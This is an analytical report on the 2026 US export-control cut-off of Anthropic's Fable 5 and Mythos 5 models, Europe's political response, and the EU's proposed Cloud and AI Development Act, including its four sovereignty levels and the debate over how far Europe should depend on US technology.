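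An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for his legal basis and criteria. If using an American cloud service from abroad counts as receiving an export, the Commerce Department could use the same kind of letter against many other services that European companies and ministries rent.

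### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. He exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable. For the next few days, selected Americans could again use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while Europeans had access to neither.

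Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised to work with the government on future releases. "A license is no longer required," he wrote, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly outside the United States. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

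### How European politicians responded

The French MEP Christophe Grudler was the harshest about American intentions, saying that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies" and was more than willing to use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Most of the others said more about dependence than about motive. Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug those who rely on it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, called the order a "wake-up call".

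Some of them called for European models. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch MEP, said Europe needed its own language models, including open-weight ones, or would "face digital colonization". Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. In Britain, Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and he wanted the country to build its own cutting-edge AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain's AI capability was now the central question for national security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, which is close to what Vance had told Europeans in Paris.

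Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, doubted that Europe should act alone and proposed that the EU form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom to pool compute. On 30 June, in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), he called Europe a digital colony in the making, caught between two AI empires, and argued for cooperation. Macron also promoted a joint effort with India. Pooling would spread the cost, and the group's size would make it a more attractive customer for chipmakers. But the group would still lack a chip supplier outside American control, and its members would have to agree on who gets computing time when it runs short.

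Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if European models trailed by only a few percentage points, closing the gap might not be worth an all-out race. She preferred smaller, more efficient models that run in smaller data centres, and alliances with like-minded countries. She also thought that talk of a race benefited the companies selling the technology. Her argument is strong for most office work, where last year's model is often good enough, but weaker for defending computer networks, because an attacker with a better model may find the flaws first. Narayan made a similar point about drones and military cyber security.

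The European Commission responded more mildly than most of the politicians. A spokesperson said that AI brought risks as well as benefits and that any measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*.

### What the cut-off proved

The episode showed that the US government can take a commercial AI model away from Europeans in an evening, without a new law and without consulting its allies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

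The order also weakened the Atlanticist argument that Washington would not damage its own exporters. The government stopped Anthropic from selling its newest product abroad while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Britain was a close ally, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

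Washington did not use the kill switch to coerce Europe, which qualifies Grudler's claim that it was willing to use one. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He demanded nothing from European governments, and the order was not connected to tariffs, digital laws or the Greenland crisis. If he had a target besides foreign spies, it was more likely Anthropic than Europe. Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery".

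An Atlanticist can add that the American system corrected itself. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter within two days. Members of Congress demanded reasons within a week, and the controls ended after 18 days. Commercial interest did not prevent the order but probably helped to shorten it. On this view, Europeans would gain more from an agreement with Washington about access than from a costly attempt to replace American models. Von der Leyen has called for an AI alliance with the United States.

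The speed of the recovery is less reassuring because Americans, who were eager for it, had lost the models only by accident. Lutnick's order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. A company able to check nationality could obey the next such order by refusing only foreigners, and there would be much less domestic pressure to lift it. The clearance of 26 June already put American institutions first.

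The practical damage was small. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few customers can have had time to build anything important on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best until that week, and so did those of OpenAI and Google. A team that had been testing Fable 5 since Tuesday could go back on Saturday to what it had used before, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the order shut down government and private projects all over the world. A similar order would do far more harm if it covered a model that a hospital had relied on for a year, or every American model at once.

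More European data centres would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic controls the model and would have had to withdraw it from a European gigafactory as well. The gigafactories could protect Europeans from this kind of order only if they ran models that Europeans had trained or downloaded.

### What buyers and governments did next

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software firm Corridor, said that companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware. Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, no government can withdraw them by writing to the developer. But Stamos was one executive describing the first days after the order, and Tom's Hardware presented his remark as evidence about American companies. It does not show that European buyers did the same, or that anyone kept the contracts after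 Fable 5 returned. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Europeans who adopt one to gain independence may face questions about its security and origin.

The clearest government decision came from France, which announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French supplier and cited the Anthropic cut-off as a reason. Officials could hardly have found and vetted a replacement within days, so the order probably hastened or helped justify a change they already had in mind. Several other moves that journalists listed that month, such as the European Parliament's switch from Google to the French search engine Qwant, came before the order.

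Mistral stood to gain the most from the order, because politicians who wanted a European alternative kept naming the Paris company and it publishes the weights of many of its models. On 16 June, Nolan wrote that Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. The talks almost certainly began before the cut-off, since investors rarely arrange a deal of that size in four days, but the order may have improved Mistral's terms.

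Anthropic's valuation was about 40 times Mistral's, and a customer who switches to Mistral for security gives up some quality. People inside the EU also disagree about how much to rely on Mistral. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes critics outside France who think that one national champion is a weak basis for a European strategy. A Finnish or Polish ministry that moved from Anthropic to Mistral would be safer from Washington but would still depend on a single foreign supplier, although one under EU law.

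### American rules after the withdrawal

Withdrawing the order restored access but did not change the powers behind it. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. European customers had no part in the arrangement, which is between the US government and Anthropic.

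Washington had not put a general rule in place by mid-July either. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models. For the time being, he pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under that order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" who get it early. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take this route, which puts considerable pressure on them to take part.

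OpenAI had already restricted a release in a similar way. On 26 June, the day of the partial clearance for Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the US government. Europeans may face this kind of control more often than a sudden cut-off. A European bank that is not on such a list keeps the access it already has, but it must defend itself with an older model while others use the new one, and officials in Washington influence how long it waits.

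## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and the dispute over reducing US dependence

On 3 June, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, which would reserve some public cloud contracts for companies under European control. The proposal came nine days before the Commerce Department cut off the Anthropic models, so the cut-off cannot have caused it. Since then, much of the argument about how far Europe should pull away from American suppliers has been about CADA.

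### Draghi's recommendation and the June package

Draghi recommended such a law in his 2024 report on European competitiveness, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Von der Leyen gave the task to Henna Virkkunen, now the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, and consultations began in October 2024, a month before Trump won the election. Some version of the law was therefore coming whoever won. Trump's conduct more plausibly affected its emphasis. The Commission now cites the risk that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services, in addition to the older concern about foreign access to data.

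The proposal is part of a larger Technological Sovereignty Package. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists the other parts as a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) gives the investment figures: €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services and AI (including the gigafactories), and €2 billion for open-source software. These add up to €422 billion. Most of this is money the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of it from private investors, and it has not settled who will pay. The InvestAI total also includes the gigafactories, so the two totals overlap.

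CADA is also meant to triple data-centre capacity, as the Commission promised in 2025. Governments would mark out zones where officials must decide on permits within 12 months, and the Commission would pick strategic projects that meet at least two of five criteria. None of the five requires a European owner, so Amazon or Microsoft could qualify. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms operators, supports the law but fears that a few large companies will crowd out smaller ones in these zones. Tripling capacity could therefore increase Europe's dependence on American cloud companies unless public buyers also change what they buy.

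The law would also help European developers of frontier models get compute. This provision is the most relevant to the loss of Fable 5, but developing a comparable model would take years, and nobody would be required to use it.

### How a contract gets its level

National governments would make the main decision, rather than the hospitals and ministries that sign the contracts. Within a year of the law's entry into force, each government would have to identify the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, in sectors such as health and energy or in defence, policing and the courts. It would consider how sensitive each activity's data are, what harm a foreign power could do with them, and what would happen if the service stopped. It would then assign the activity level 2, 3 or 4. All other activities would get level 1. The Commission would write the assessment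 method and could overrule a government that set an inappropriate level.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions that cloud companies must meet. The last column of the table shows how the Commission estimates public-sector work would be divided.

| Level | Main conditions | Can a US-controlled company qualify? | Share of workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
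| 1 | EU-based provider, equipment and data; the provider assesses itself | Yes | 70% |
| 2 | Independent audit; staff in the EU; safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | Yes, if it can prove the safeguards | 20% |
| 3 | EU control; staff who are EU citizens | Not at present | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain | No | 1% |

About 10% of public-sector workloads would thus fall under a strong sovereignty standard, if "strong" means that American-controlled companies normally cannot qualify. This is a forecast of decisions that 27 governments have yet to make, and it counts workloads rather than contracts or spending. It also excludes private companies, which would not have to follow the levels. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the Commission could later require some private companies in critical sectors to assess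 the same risks.

The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the European cloud market to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. That would roughly restore their 2017 share. Even if they won every workload at levels 3 and 4, they would gain only a tenth of the public sector, which is itself part of a larger market, so most of the increase would have to come from customers who remained free to choose an American supplier.

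None of the levels covers hardware. A cloud service could reach level 4 while running entirely on Nvidia chips, so the law would do nothing about the dependence on US chips that the EU reinforced by promising to buy $40 billion of them.

### The CLOUD Act and American orders

Virkkunen said the US CLOUD Act made the stricter levels "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). The 2018 law lets US authorities, usually with a warrant or court order, make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the data are on a server in Frankfurt. A customer can reduce the risk by encrypting its files and keeping the key, because the company can then hand over only encrypted data. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model usually has to process unencrypted data on the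 provider's machines.

The US government can shut down a service through sanctions, which Trump used against Khan, or export controls, which Lutnick used against Anthropic. The CLOUD Act gives it no such power. A European ministry that encrypts its data to guard against CLOUD Act requests could therefore still lose its provider suddenly.

At level 2, a company under foreign control must show that it has measures to stop its owner's government from reading customers' data, interrupting the service or making it apply foreign sanctions. An American parent company must obey American sanctions, whatever its European subsidiary promises. An auditor who took the condition literally might therefore fail every American-controlled provider, although the Commission evidently expects some to pass. Because level 2 covers twice as much work as levels 3 and 4 combined, how auditors interpret this condition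 could matter more to American companies than their exclusion from the top levels.

Level 3 also has an exception that lets companies from a foreign country qualify if the Commission recognises that country. The Commission can do so only if the country cannot force a provider to interrupt its service and has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. Lutnick's letter of 12 June was a measure that impeded this supply.

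### A hospital's contract

Suppose a public hospital in Utrecht stores its patient records with Microsoft and needs a new contract. The Dutch government first decides whether this work helps preserve public order. If not, the hospital needs only level 1, and Microsoft can bid through a European subsidiary once the authorities have accepted its self-assessment. The level 1 conditions would not protect the hospital from a CLOUD Act demand or an American order to stop the service.

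If the government assigned level 2, Microsoft would have to pass the audit. At level 3, it could not bid unless the Commission had recognised the United States. Without that recognition, the hospital would need a provider under EU control and would have up to 12 months to move its records. But if no recognised provider offered a reasonable alternative, or if using one would cost disproportionately more, the hospital could justify an exception and stay with Microsoft. A defence ministry would have less freedom, because the Commission's method would have to assign the most critical activities to the highest level.

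If the hospital also bought an innovative AI system to read scans, it would have to give bidders credit for contributing to a European cloud and AI industry. The proposed act calls this "Union added value" and requires it to be "ancillary and not decisive", so a clearly better American system would still win.

If Parliament and the Council adopted the law at the end of 2027, governments would finish their first assessments by the end of 2028. The hospital might not have to move until the end of 2029, about 11 months after Trump's term ends.

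### Too strict or too weak

American technology companies object to the principle, as their trade association, CCIA, did in a statement titled *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS argues that regulators should look less at the "passport of the provider" and more at whether customers keep practical, legal and technical control of their data. CMS also warns that the ownership rules could spread from government to banks and private health care.

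The complaint is accurate about levels 3 and 4, which sort companies by who controls them. But ownership matters in practice because a parent company must obey its own government. The United States also favours its own suppliers. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites a Trump order that supports exports of complete AI packages, from chips to cloud services, containing only American providers' products.

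European critics mostly say that the law is too weak. In November, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argued in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, that it would probably preserve the status quo. Their main objection is to the public-order test, which keeps about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1 without a risk assessment. They fear that level 1 would become a maximum as well as a minimum, so that a city might be unable to demand stricter protection for its ordinary services. They also expect level 2 to allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies, and they worry that the Commission could recognise the United States for level 3 after the law has passed, perhaps under political pressure.

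The Commission probably chose the public-order test because World Trade Organization rules on government purchasing allow exceptions to protect public order but not to help domestic companies grow. The EU and the United States have both accepted those rules. If Parliament dropped the test, as Warso and Irion recommend, the American complaint of discrimination would have a stronger legal basis.

European suppliers also want stricter rules. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), from an association of cloud providers, praises the definitions at level 3 and above but says subcontractors could get around them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tech Sovereignty Package* calls for stricter sovereignty rules as the baseline for all public cloud contracts. Both groups represent companies that would gain business from such rules, while CCIA's members would lose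 business.

### Did Washington weaken the draft?

EuroStack, a group of European technology executives and campaigners, compared the final package with a version leaked on 27 May and says in *EC's Tech Sovereignty Package* that the Commission "walked back" several items under pressure in that final week. The comparison is good evidence that the Commission softened the package late, but it does not show who asked for the changes. The US government, American companies, European customers who rely on them, and governments that dislike buy-European rules all had a clear motive to seek them.

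The EU has also softened its AI Act, its main law on AI, and the evidence for this is better. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to deal with problems in applying the Act and to lighten the burden on companies (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May 2026 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026).

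European industry's lobbying explains better than US pressure why the EU chose to soften its AI rules in the omnibus and not the Digital Services Act. Vance had attacked European AI regulation in Paris, but European companies also wanted it delayed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, and Draghi had criticised the burden of EU digital rules a year before that. If Washington had been the main influence, the EU should also have relaxed the Digital Services Act, which the Trump administration attacked more often. Instead, the Commission fined X under that law about two weeks after proposing the omnibus. US pressure may still have made a delay easier to agree on.

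### Parliament and the governments

CADA was still before Parliament and the Council in mid-November 2026, and both must agree on a text before it can become law. The centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D and the Greens all questioned the four-level system when the Commission presented it, according to Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from European Parliament groups to European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package*. The liberal group Renew Europe called the package "a step when we needed a leap" in *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). In Greens/EFA's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package falls short*, Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak doubted that the package would secure long-term independence from the United States without clear "Made in Europe" requirements. These four groups hold a majority of seats. In November, MEPs were still arguing that the law should give Europe more control over essential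 technologies while helping its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026).

Governments are more divided. In the 2022 dispute over cloud certificates, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden questioned rules that would exclude foreign-owned providers, while France led the supporters. The objectors had different interests. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies, Poland and Estonia depend on American troops, and the Dutch and the Nordic countries usually favour open trade.

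Some member states moved toward reducing their dependence on American technology in 2025. The Danish digital ministry began replacing Microsoft's office software with an open-source product, and the Dutch parliament passed motions calling for less dependence on American cloud companies. Neither step committed the Danish or Dutch government to excluding those companies by EU law. In December 2025 the Council, where all 27 governments sit, asked the Commission to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services in CADA and to address the reach of foreign laws in "highly critical use cases". This was a limited but real shift from 2022. It came before the January 2026 crisis over Greenland and the June cut-off, so neither event can explain it.

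The seven objectors of 2022 could not block the law by themselves. Blocking it takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and the seven have about 20%. With Germany they would have about 38%. The strictness of the final rules may therefore depend more on Germany than on the governments closest to the United States.

### How close to stay

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads EuroStack, wants Europeans to favor European suppliers. In *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts* she calls Europe a "digital colony" and argues that its technological future depends on building things there. The best argument for her position is that European providers need large customers to match American ones, but cannot win those customers until they do. Governments could break this circle because they buy on a large scale and can wait for European providers to catch up.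 The Centre for European Reform (2026) adds that EuroStack increasingly cares about who earns the profits from digital technology, which is a reason to buy European even if Washington never cuts off access to American services.

Favouring European providers also has drawbacks. They would have less reason to improve if they were sheltered from American competition, and a hospital that paid more for a worse service would be using its health budget to subsidise the industry. How much worse the service would be depends on the task. After the Commission ran its own tender for sovereign cloud services, EU Reporter published an account describing European providers as "closing the gap" in quality. But the tender covered only some kinds of service, and the account reads like the Commission praising its own purchase. The gap remains much wider for frontier models than for storage.

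In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues for selective sovereignty. She thinks Europe cannot control all its technology but should not resign itself to being a vassal. She begins with the Anthropic cut-off, which she thinks revealed how harmful dependence is. The advantage of selectivity is that a country pays for independence only where losing a supplier would do serious harm. CADA follows this logic, with strict rules for a tenth of public work and loose ones for most of the rest. Choosing the right tenth is difficult because ordinary systems depend on each other. A ministry with a level 4 database may still be unable to work if its staff cannot log in or read their email.

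Atlanticists begin with defence. NATO relies on American intelligence, air defence and nuclear weapons, and European governments that want American help for Ukraine have reason to avoid a quarrel over cloud contracts. That help has included technology. In 2022 Ukraine moved government data to American cloud companies to protect it from Russian attacks. For Estonia, Russia is a more immediate danger than losing access to Microsoft's services. But Washington also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025 to press it towards negotiations. An ally that depends heavily on American protection therefore has strong reason both to stay on good terms with Washington and to prepare in case relations worsen.

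A common market among allies would also give companies more customers and spread the cost of competing with China. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Tech Sovereignty Package can strengthen Europe but must encourage investment more* (2026), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads an industry association that includes American companies, welcomed CADA partly because it keeps markets open to "innovative companies from allied partners". This openness is consistent with the view that technological sovereignty requires only the freedom to switch suppliers. The EU's Data Act already makes it easier to change cloud providers, but customers can switch only if another supplier is good enough.

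At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the cut-off, von der Leyen called for an AI alliance between the United States and Europe. Such an alliance would be most valuable to European users if it guaranteed them access to frontier models, or at least notice and a hearing before they lost it. The August 2025 trade statement is a discouraging precedent, since the United States promised only to "endeavour" to help with chip exports. Europe does have something to offer. *Why the United States Needs Europe* (Bosticco, 2026) describes it as a vast market and a co-producer of American technology. ASML's machines are the obvious example. Bosticco argues that the United States can outcompete China only if it gives its allies a stake in new technology instead of exploiting their dependence. Washington would have to accept limits on its export controls before Europeans could rely on an alliance.
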